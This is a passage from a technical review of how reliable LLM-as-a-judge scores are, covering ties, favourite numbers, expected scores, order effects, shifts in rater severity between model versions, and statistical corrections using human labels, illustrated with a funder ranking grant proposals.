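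Li and colleagues did not repeat the unchanged prompt, so some of the changes in the table may be due to variation between runs. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated their unchanged prompt and also ran a harsher test, reversing the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini repeated its score 90.1% of the time under the same prompt but gave the equivalent score only 65.2% of the time under the reversed one. The newer GPT-5.4 had a much smaller drop, from 86.2% to 81.9%. On a ten-point scale, however, its drop was 15.5 percentage points.

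Reversal probably exposes a preference for certain numbers more than it exposes anchoring. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, found that small open models favour some numbers even when the prompt asks for a random one and there is nothing to rate. Xu and colleagues also found that a score's position in the list of options affects how often raters choose it, and they recommend averaging over rubrics that together put each score in each position equally often.

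Kim's team found that averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales also raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though never by more than 0.04. Averaging any two runs might have produced part of that gain. The direction of the scale mattered more for rankings. On BiGGen Bench, two of the seven raters put a different system in first place when 1 meant excellent.

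## Score distributions: round numbers, ties and finer scores from probabilities

Raters often use only a few of the values on a scale, and the resulting ties make it harder to choose between items.

### Which numbers raters use

In an early count published in 2024, Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 gave to news summaries on a 1–100 scale. Most scores were between 70 and 100, with peaks at multiples of five and ten. Scores such as 92 were rare, and the models almost never gave scores from 1 to 60.

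Those models are obsolete, but newer models' scores also cluster. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot questions from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values, and 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same question received identical scores. The reference scores tied for only 16.1% of pairs, so equal quality explains few of GPT-5's ties.

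Even 20 overstates the number of useful levels. If a rater used $k$ values equally often and at random, two answers would tie $1/k$ of the time, so a tie rate of 66.5% corresponds to about 1.5 values. An evenly split pass-or-fail mark would have produced fewer ties, at 50%. GPT-5's scores differed more between questions than between answers to the same question, but only differences between answers to the same question help someone choose one. When Landesberg forced the scores onto a 20-step scale, the tie rate and the quality of the chosen answers barely changed.

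*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a more extreme case on Thai bar-exam essays. The scale had half-point steps, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 3.5 or 7.5 to the 15 answers that other raters also graded. In a larger set of 150 scores, it also gave a few 1.5s and 5.5s. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the model seems to have assessed the essays properly and then used only a few of the available scores.

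Models probably favour round scores because they are trained on text in which people write "80" and "90" far more often than "83". Stureborg and colleagues note that school marks below 60 are also rare. Nobody has shown that this is the whole explanation, but it fits Asato and colleagues' finding that models favour certain numbers even when they have nothing to rate.

### Scores near the top and scores near the middle

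Raters of chatbot answers tend to bunch their scores near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the better answers often averaged above 8 on a 1–10 scale, and the worse answers averaged only slightly lower.

On other tasks, the scores move toward the middle. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested this with clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. Human scorers had rated each drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The sample had 97 drawings rated 0 and 100 at each of the other ratings.

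GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, but it often moved the highest and lowest scores toward the middle. Of the 100 drawings with a human score of 5, it gave 22 a 5 and 60 a 4. It also gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0. Part of this is unavoidable, since an error on a 5 can only go down. But a vision model trained on such drawings had the same constraint and made fewer errors toward the middle (25.6%, against 34.0% for GPT-5).

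GPT-5's errors at the two ends of the scale probably have different causes. It gave a 0 to 34 of the true zeros and to only 2 of the drawings that deserved a 1, so it could distinguish these levels but tended to avoid the lowest score. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to use the end of the scale too. But a rater that only avoided the top score would still give more 5s to the better drawings, so GPT-5 probably couldn't separate 4s from 5s the way the human scorers did.

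Adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each level, raised the share of correct 5s from 22% to 52% and of correct 0s from 35% to 41%. The prompt already described each level in words, but this did not prevent the problem, and the examples only reduced it.

### What ties do to rankings

A tie is the right result when two items are equally good. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave raters pairs of answers with the same content, only one of which displayed citations. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited version 85.8% of the time, although every pair should have been a tie. Telling raters to ignore citations fixed this, but strict versions of the instruction also produced ties where one answer had a gap in its reasoning that human annotators had noticed. Ties are therefore evidence of a coarse rater only if the items differ in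 quality.

Ties also make rank correlations hard to compare. Suppose that the reference has no ties, that the rater ties a share $t$ of the pairs, and that it orders a share $a$ of the remaining pairs correctly. Three common coefficients are then

$$\gamma = 2a-1, \qquad \tau_b = (2a-1)\sqrt{1-t}, \qquad \tau_a = (2a-1)(1-t)$$

Gamma ignores tied pairs, while the two versions of Kendall's τ penalise them to different degrees. GPT-5 tied 66.5% of the pairs in Landesberg's test and ordered 67.6% of the others correctly. Those scores give a gamma of 0.35, a $\tau_b$ of 0.20 and a $\tau_a$ of 0.12. A rater can raise its gamma by giving ties on all the hard pairs.

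Ties do the most damage when scores are used to pick the best answer. In 99% of Landesberg's sets of four answers, at least two answers shared the top score, so the choice between them was random. Selecting by GPT-5's scores achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over picking at random, even though many developers would have accepted the scores' correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers.

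The rule for breaking ties can then affect the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) used a rater to choose the best of eight attempts at reading a table. When attempts tied, taking the earliest achieved 14.2% of the possible improvement, taking the latest 6.1%, and choosing one at random 19.1%. With only 40 tables, none of these was clearly better than ignoring the scores.

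Ties matter much less for the overall order of a long list. *Street-Level AI* (2025) randomly broke ties in households' scores from assessment tools that were not language models. Any two of the resulting rankings had a correlation above 0.98, because tied households are next to each other in the ranking and reordering them moves none of them far. This is little help to the funder with 50 proposals and one grant, who still has to break a tie for first place.

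Asking the rater for another decimal would break the tie, but often arbitrarily. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) compared Gemini's scores with human choices on 112 pairs of answers. When the scores differed by two or more points on the ten-point scale, people nearly always chose the higher-scored answer, but the study advises against treating a one-point gap as a real difference in rank. A smaller gap from such a rater, such as 8.4 against 8.5, would also be too small to rank the answers.

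### The case for expected scores

The best argument for finer scores is that the rater may have more information than it prints. The expected score recovers some of it by weighting each possible score $s$ by its probability $p(s)$:

$$E = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

Suppose the funder's rater uses a 1–5 scale and gives two proposals these probabilities:

| Score | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0% |
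| 3 | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest score | 4 | 4 |
| Expected score | 3.7 | 4.2 |

At temperature 0, both proposals get a 4. B's expected score is half a point higher than A's, because the rater gives B a higher probability of a 5 and a lower probability of a 3 or less.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such differences match human preferences. They used GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs of answers with a known winner, counting a tie as half right. The mean of the distribution was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, using the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such pairs, from 84.0% to 88.0%. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72.2% to 79.3%.

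Ties explain nearly all of GPT-4o's gain. Its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and using the means gave the right answer in 72% of those. Raising accuracy from 50% to 72% on those pairs adds 3.7 percentage points overall, out of an actual gain of 4.0.

Wang and colleagues then widened the scale from 9 levels to 99. GPT-4o's results on RewardBench were:

| | 9 levels | 99 levels |
|---|---|---|
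| Ties between likeliest scores | 17% | 20% |
| Ties between means rounded to whole numbers | 16% | 3% |
| Accuracy of the likeliest score | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy of the rounded mean | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy of the unrounded mean | 88.0% | 86.7% |

With eleven times as many options, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, presumably because it kept favouring the same ones. The wider scale improved the rounded mean only by restoring detail that rounding had removed on the 9-level scale, and it did not improve the unrounded mean.

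The tied pairs suggest that the first decimal of GPT-4o's mean score on the 9-level scale helped to order answers, and that the second helped little or not at all. When the rounded means tied on that scale, the digits after the decimal point identified the better answer 67% of the time. One step on the 99-level scale is about 0.08 of a step on the 9-level scale, so a whole number there is worth roughly one extra decimal place. When the rounded means tied on the 99-level scale, the remaining digits were right only 53% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing with about 90 pairs. Digits that are right 67% of the time are useful over hundreds of pairs but are weak evidence about any single pair.

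*TrustJudge*, by a different team (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), argues more generally that taking the most likely score discards information. It proves that two different probability distributions can have the same most likely score but different expected scores, as proposals A and B do. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the discarded information concerns quality. The expected score also discards information, since a rater certain of a 4 and a rater split evenly between 3 and 5 both have an expected score of 4.0.

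TrustJudge asks the model for a score out of 100, computes the expected score from the model's probabilities and converts it to the original five-point scale. With this method, the rate at which Llama 3.1 70B's scores conflicted with its own choices in pairwise comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Some of this drop is automatic, because two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the pairwise comparison has a winner, and expected scores rarely tie.

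The 100-point scale contributed little. When the components were tested separately, expected scores alone lowered Llama 70B's conflict rate to 17.1%, and adding the 100-point scale raised it to 17.9%. The same addition lowered GPT-4o's rate from 25.5% to 24.0%. Li and colleagues also found that a 0–5 scale agreed with human scores at least as well as finer scales did. Most of the useful detail therefore seems to come from the probabilities rather than from a finer scale in the prompt.

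### What expected scores leave out

Better ordering doesn't make the scores more accurate. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score for GPT-4o was closer to the reference than the ordinary whole-number score in 50.3% of cases, about the same as chance. For the small Llama 3.2 3B, the figure was 45.4%.

Expected scores still include the rater's severity and its stable misjudgements about particular items. Averaging can also pull scores further toward the middle, since a proposal gets an expected score of 5.0 only if the rater assigns no probability to any lower score. In the essay-scoring audit *LLM Judges as Raters*, severity affected uses that depended on the absolute scores but had no demonstrable effect on how the raters compared with one another.

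Many recent models don't provide token probabilities, so the funder may have to estimate the expected score from repeated runs. With one random run per proposal, B would score higher 48.5% of the time and A 12.5%, and they would tie the other 39%. The true gap of 0.5 would reach 1.96 standard errors at about 14 runs per proposal.

Averaging repeated runs gives finer scores but doesn't always improve agreement with experts. Stureborg and colleagues could not get GPT-4's probabilities, so they averaged ten runs at temperature 1 and compared the result with single scores at temperature 0. On the 1–5 scale, the correlation with experts (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.339 to 0.397. On the 1–10 scale, it fell from 0.428 to 0.389. On the 1–100 scale, averaging raised the number of possible scores from 100 to 991 but did not improve the correlation, which went from 0.383 to 0.379. The higher temperature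 may have cancelled some of the benefit of averaging.

Score probabilities also add less information when the model writes out its reasoning before scoring. When GPT-4o explained its judgement first, the average standard deviation of its score distribution on RewardBench fell from 10.3% of the scale to 3.9%. The mean was still more accurate than the most likely score, but its advantage shrank from 4.0 percentage points to 2.3.

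### Correcting for favourite numbers

If a model likes the number 7, its expected scores will also lean toward 7. Asato and colleagues proposed a correction in 2026 that measures this preference and removes part of it. They prompt the model for a random whole number within the scale, using ten wordings, and average the probabilities it gives each number. A rater with no favourites would give every number the same probability. The correction then adjusts the probability $p(s)$ from the actual rating:

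$$\tilde p(s) \propto p(s)\left(\frac{u}{r(s)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here $u$ is the equal share each number should have received, $r(s)$ is the share $s$ actually received, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

The rater from earlier gives 10% to "6", 50% to "7", 35% to "8" and 5% to "9" on a ten-point scale. If it picks 7 in 40% of random draws, and 6, 8 and 9 in 10% each, the correction with $\lambda$ at 0.5 halves the weight of "7". After rescaling, "7" has 33% and "8" has 47%, so the most likely score changes from 7 to 8. The expected score moves only from 7.35 to 7.47.

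Asato and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores for the version whose random-number prompt describes the rating task.

| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.617 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.380 |
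| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.138 |

Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average of the other four models rose only from 0.755 to 0.776. An older correction, based on the scores a model gives to empty inputs, did better on relatedness and helpfulness and slightly worse on summaries.

The correction barely helped with chatbot answers, the task most like rating proposals. It also needs token probabilities and a set of human-scored examples for choosing $\lambda$; these experiments used 208 to 1,500 per task. All the scales had five or six points, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a 0–100 scale, where clumping is a bigger problem.

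### Choosing between two items

Pairwise comparison avoids favourite numbers. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while direct comparison tied on 3.9%. GPT-5 achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement with separate scores and 61.2% with direct comparison. Where the scores tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often detect a difference that its scores didn't show. The sample included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raised the totals for both formats. Landesberg also reports that direct comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four candidates and a limited number of calls.

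However, the choice can depend on which answer comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a test called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. The rater compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. The answers come from six models of different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version, so their quality is much closer in the hard version.

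| Rater | Inconsistent when the order is swapped, easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Human raters | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures come from 20 graduate students and 50 questions. Different students judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people and are not a fair benchmark for the models. The models' figures include ordinary variation between runs. Still, GPT-5-Chat contradicted itself on more than 40% of pairs in the hard version, which resembles a shortlist of good proposals.

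A rater can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which makes a ranking impossible. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. On the hard version, the average was 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Order effects account for nearly all of these changes. Gemini's verdict depended on the order for 25.0% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs, and each of those needs at least one change. The same calculation for GPT-5-Chat gives 6.5. Preference cycles therefore added little, although some may be hidden among the order-dependent pairs.

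Wang, Song and colleagues found that most of the contradictions in their data involved ties, as when A equals B and B equals C, but C beats A. A rater can produce this pattern without making a mistake. If three proposals are worth 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and a rater can only detect gaps above 0.5, it should tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but still prefer the third to the first. Forcing a winner in each pair would hide the rater's limited resolution without improving it.

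Averaging the probabilities from both orders before taking a verdict is a better-supported remedy for order effects. Wang and colleagues, who also compared means with likeliest scores, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with an option to declare a tie. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took a verdict from each order and combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first. Like the expected score, this method requires access to token probabilities.

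Comparing every pair of the funder's 50 proposals in both orders would take 2,450 calls, while scoring each proposal once would take 50. The funder could avoid most of those calls by comparing only the leading few proposals, but it would learn only which of them is best, and even that one may not deserve a grant.

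## Comparisons with human ratings, other raters and later model versions

Deciding whether a proposal deserves a grant requires a score with a fixed meaning, but a rater's scores alone don't show how strict it is. Measuring that requires comparing them with scores from people, other models, or the next version of the same model. An unusually thorough comparison from August 2026 did all three with school essays.

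### Twelve raters and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* reports an audit by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, an independent researcher. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting data (pre-registration), which makes it harder to pick tests that suit the results. Twelve models from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times at temperature 0.7. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP, because the twelfth became unavailable partway through. The ENEM rubric gives up to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five competencies, so totals run from 0 to 1,000.

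The twelve models had similar correlations with the human ENEM scores, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but differed greatly in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a gap of 219 points. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because subtracting the same number of points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

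Trained people differ much less than the models. Two markers had scored each English essay, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the eleven models' averages spanned 15% to 33%. Eleven raters will naturally span a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the markers'.

Severity also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest rater on ENEM but ranked in the middle on the English essays, where Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient rater on ENEM, scored below the human markers on all four English sets. Rewording the rubric mostly preserved the models' order from strict to lenient in Portuguese (Kendall's τ of 0.89) but not in English (0.56). The funder therefore can't use a model's severity in a published study to correct proposal scores.

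Sunkavalli found no harm from severity in a pre-registered test that ranked raters by their agreement with people, before and after removing each rater's severity. Sixteen pairs of raters swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement measure, and chance alone could have produced one as large as 0.107. The test could only have detected large effects, so it is weak evidence that severity is harmless when choosing a rater.

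### How large a gap one essay score can support

Every rater scored every ENEM essay three times, so the audit can separate the sources of variance. Real differences between essays on the same topic account for 13,716 squared points, differences in rater severity for 4,048, rater-item interaction for 3,471 and run noise for 1,877. Formulas from measurement theory use these variances to calculate how far apart two essays' scores must be before error is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

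| Comparison of two essays | Variance of the error | SEM | Smallest detectable difference | Distinguishable levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, one run, counting noise only | 1,877 | 43 | 120 | 4.4 |
| One rater, one run | 5,348 | 73 | 203 | 2.5 |
| One rater, unlimited runs | 3,471 | 59 | 163 | 3.0 |
| A different rater for each essay, one run | 9,396 | 97 | 269 | 1.9 |
| The same twelve raters for both, one run each | 446 | 21 | 59 | 7.7 |

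When the same rater scores two essays once each, the scores must differ by about 200 points, or one 40-point step on each of the five competencies. If different raters score the essays, their severity no longer cancels out, and the gap must be about 270 points. On a ten-point scale, these gaps are 2.0 and 2.7 points, so the first digit is doubtful and the hundredths in the funder's 7.43 are meaningless. These thresholds are averages, and run noise differed about sixfold between the raters.

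Setting the temperature to 0 could help no more than unlimited runs do. It also barely changed how severely each rater scored, since each rater's average score at temperature 0 was within 9 points of its average at 0.7.

The calculation assumes that the consensus of many raters is the right answer, so a flaw that all twelve models miss adds nothing to the interaction term. The human scores suggest that the true error may be larger. After Sunkavalli removed each rater's average offset, the rater's scores still typically differed from the human score by about 160 points, more than twice the SEM of 73. With an error that large, two scores would have to be about 440 points apart to be reliably different. But the 160 points also include the human scorers' errors, which could account for most of the excess over the SEM.

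The English essays allow a fairer test, because the disagreement between the two trained markers gives a benchmark. Sunkavalli predicted that the models would match this benchmark, but the best model did so on only one of the four sets. On a set with a top mark of 6, its typical error was 0.85 points, while the two markers typically differed by 0.63. The models were still highly consistent with themselves, with nine of the twelve reaching a reliability of 0.80 on ENEM from a single run.

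Results on essays may not hold for other tasks. The ENEM rubric is official and detailed, and the models scored the essays without reasoning first. Newer models are now available. Research proposals could produce more interaction, since reviewers have more reasons to disagree about them, but these data cannot confirm that.

### Later versions of the same model

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company.

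| Change of model | Shift in average ENEM score | Correlation with human scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain, and they went in different directions. Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one release and much stricter in the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would see a false decline of 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. Because Sunkavalli used every model through Amazon's cloud service, a change in the serving software could have contributed to the shifts.

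Sunkavalli had expected such changes to go unnoticed, because severity would shift while agreement with people stayed the same. This prediction was also wrong. Correlation barely changed, but weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more heavily, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 it fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Whether a team would notice a new version therefore depends on which statistic it tracks.

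Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. To check for shifts, the funder could keep a fixed set of old proposals and score them again after each update. Saving the old version's scores is safer than relying on running it again, because providers sometimes withdraw models, as happened to Sonnet 4 during the audit.

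### Separate calls for each sub-score

When a rater produces five sub-scores in one output, a general impression may affect all of them. Educational researchers call this halo. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between sub-scores that remains after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the rater's severity.

When the models and trained markers scored the same English essays on the same traits, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone marker. The pre-registered comparison had given the opposite result, with more halo in the models (0.26) than in the markers (0.15), but its model figure came from Portuguese essays and its human figure from English ones. Sunkavalli ran the same-essay comparison after seeing the pre-registered result and considers the question unresolved.

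The remedy, scoring each competency in a separate call, has clearer support. When six of the cheaper models rescored 125 essays this way, halo fell for five of them, and the median across the six fell from 0.31 to 0.16. If these correlations reflect shared errors, the formula for checklist totals implies that the standard error of a five-part total would fall by about 14%, a modest gain for five times as many calls. Separate calls are easier to justify when someone wants to use the sub-scores themselves, for instance to tell an applicant that the method is weaker than the budget.

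### What 100 human-scored essays repaired

Human scores can correct a rater's severity. The simplest method subtracts the average difference between the rater's scores and the human ones. Linear equating also stretches or shrinks the rater's scores to match the spread of the human scores, and equipercentile equating replaces each score with the human score at the same percentile. Sunkavalli fitted all three methods on 100 human-scored essays and tested them on other essays. The last two columns of the table give results for Nova Lite with a pass mark of 600, as shares of all essays.

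| Correction | Typical error, average of all raters | Should pass, but failed | Should fail, but passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Subtract the average difference | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Subtracting the average difference substantially reduced the errors at the pass mark, but 26% of the essays still got the wrong result. It also corrected the false decline between Sonnet versions almost exactly, leaving an average error of 0.1 points. But the error for any one set of 100 essays would usually be up to 13 points in either direction, so the last digit of a corrected group average is still unreliable.

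This correction requires few human scores. Using human scores for ten essays reduced the typical error from 191 to 167 points, more than three-quarters of the reduction achieved with 100. The remaining errors are specific to individual essays, so a correction applied to all scores can't remove them.

A single offset may also be wrong for the best and worst work. On ENEM, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this difference comes from the sorting, because a harsh human score can put an essay in the bottom fifth. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one marker's scores and compared the models' scores with the other marker's. The models' scores were still compressed toward the middle on two of the four sets, but the effect disappeared on one and reversed on another. The funder would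 need human scores for strong and weak proposals to find out which case applies.

### Correcting a pass rate

Many evaluations report the share of answers that pass, but a rater's mistakes can make this share too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026) adapts a correction from disease screening. The correction requires the rater's sensitivity, which is the share of truly correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails.

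Take a rater with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 1,000 answers of which 300 are correct. It passes 270 of the correct answers and, by mistake, 210 of the 700 incorrect ones. The observed pass rate is 48% and the true rate is 30%. If $p$ is the observed rate, $\theta$ the true rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, then

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

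The second equation is the first one solved for $\theta$. Here it gives (0.48 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 0.18/0.6, which is 30%.

Nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly, so people have to label a sample of answers to estimate them. With $n$ answers to evaluate, and human labels for $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

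Dividing by the denominator, 0.6, makes every error 1.67 times as large. With 100 labels of each kind, about three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

| Estimate of the pass rate | Result, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 1,000 answers | 48% ± 3 |
| Corrected with 200 human labels, 1,000 answers | 30% ± 12 |
| Corrected with 200 human labels, unlimited answers | 30% ± 11 |
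| 200 human labels on a random sample, no LLM rater | 30% ± 6 |

The uncorrected rate looks the most precise, but its interval is far from the true rate. It would be honest to report the rate as "about 30%", without a decimal place. Intervals from real data are similarly wide. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six chatbots' win rates, the corrected intervals extended 9 to 13 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

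In the table's last row, the 200 labels are twice as precise without the LLM. Their formula implies that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the rater can add anything to a fixed number of labels. None of the seven models they tested on human votes between chatbots met this threshold, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

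Finer scales need far more labels. Lee and colleagues extend the correction to several score levels by estimating how often the rater gives each score to answers that deserve each of the other scores. A scale with $k$ levels requires $k(k-1)$ of these estimates, which is 2 for pass or fail, 20 for a five-point scale and 10,100 for whole numbers from 0 to 100. Collecting enough labels to estimate all 10,100 is impractical.

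### Using one correction for several models

The correction is attractive mainly because an evaluator might be able to reuse labels, measuring the rater's sensitivity and specificity once and applying them to every model. But this only works if the rater's error rates are the same for all of them. If its specificity were 0.6 instead of 0.7 for a second model that is also right 30% of the time, that model would pass 55% of the time. The old correction would turn this into 42%, so two equally accurate models would appear to be 12 points apart.

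Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but uncorrected ratings from Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same sensitivity and specificity increased this false deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3 that excluded the true difference.

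This happened because the rater's Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this index, which is 0 for a rater that guesses. Correcting each model with its own labels avoided the confident mistake, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, another method, starts from each model's human-labelled accuracy and uses the LLM's verdicts only to adjust it. It identified the right winner but overstated the lead, at 14.9 points.

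On mathematics questions the two models were almost equal, and the rater's index did not clearly differ between them. Applying the same correction to both still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and the index separately for each model, and making a weaker claim when these values are poor. Even good values give little reassurance when the models being compared are close.

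### Items with no single right rating

Every correction so far treats the human label as the truth. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that many items have several reasonable ratings. One person might call a sarcastic comment toxic and another might not, without either making a mistake. Most studies make people choose one option, so the labels don't show when another option was also reasonable.

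An early version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* includes a proof that forced choices can't reveal which answers people would accept. Suppose that 40 of 100 people find only "toxic" reasonable, 20 find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 40 would accept either but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick. "Toxic" gets 40 votes, although 80 people would accept it. It would also get 40 votes if the other 60 people all rejected it. An LLM that accepts both answers but tends to pick "toxic" when forced would look wrong when compared with the 40 people who also accept both, even though it agrees with them.

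The method used to judge model raters can change which one an evaluator chooses. Guerdan and colleagues propose judging raters against all the ratings that would be reasonable for each item, and they compared this with the usual method on 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The rater chosen using the usual method sometimes performed worse than the one chosen using theirs, by as much as 31%.

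The average score from a defined panel is meaningful even if its members would accept more than one score. But adding raters won't make the score for a disputed item precise. If specialists can defend any score from 6 to 8 for a proposal, "6 to 8" is more informative than 7.43, and it shows the funder that the choice may depend on which considerations matter most.

### Rankings without human labels

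Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that whether a ranking could still be reliable when the rater's quality is unknown depends on the number of score levels. The simplex in the title is a geometric figure on which each point represents a distribution of scores.

With two levels, the true order of the models can be recovered from enough data if the rater has the same error rates for every model and passes good answers more often than bad ones. The observed pass rate is $p = (q_0+q_1-1)\theta + (1-q_0)$, which rises with $\theta$ whenever the Youden index, $q_0+q_1-1$, is positive. The better model will therefore have the higher pass rate even if the rater is harsh and inaccurate.

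With three or more levels, this can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose a rater gives two models these scores:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers scored 1 | 40% | 55% |
| Share scored 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Share scored 3 | 10% | 35% |
| Average if the rater is always right | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| True average if the rater scores 40% of the answers that deserve a 2 as a 1 | 2.03 | 1.87 |

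B is ahead if the rater is perfect, but A is ahead if it scores middling answers too low. The scores fit both explanations equally well, and adding digits to the averages would not change that, so we can rank A and B only with outside knowledge of the rater.

Large gaps between models' scores can still be reliable, because no plausible pattern of rater errors would reverse them. On MT-Bench, where the models were far apart, nearly every method that Vossler and colleagues tried produced almost the correct order. On Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems scored on three levels, ordinary 95% intervals for the models' ranks contained the reference rank only 54% of the time. Intervals that allowed the rater's errors to vary between models contained it 72% of the time, and up to 90% when they allowed for a lot of variation. Vossler and colleagues recommend using at least two raters and checking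 how much the ranking changes under different assumptions about their errors.

The two-level result depends on the rater making the same errors for every model. That condition did not hold in Fiedler's biology test, where a pass-or-fail verdict put the wrong model ahead. The theorem also concerns systems with many scored answers. It could help the funder compare two AI tools that each write hundreds of proposals, but not judge a single proposal, which gives the rater only one thing to pass or fail.

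## Safety leaderboards and audit scores

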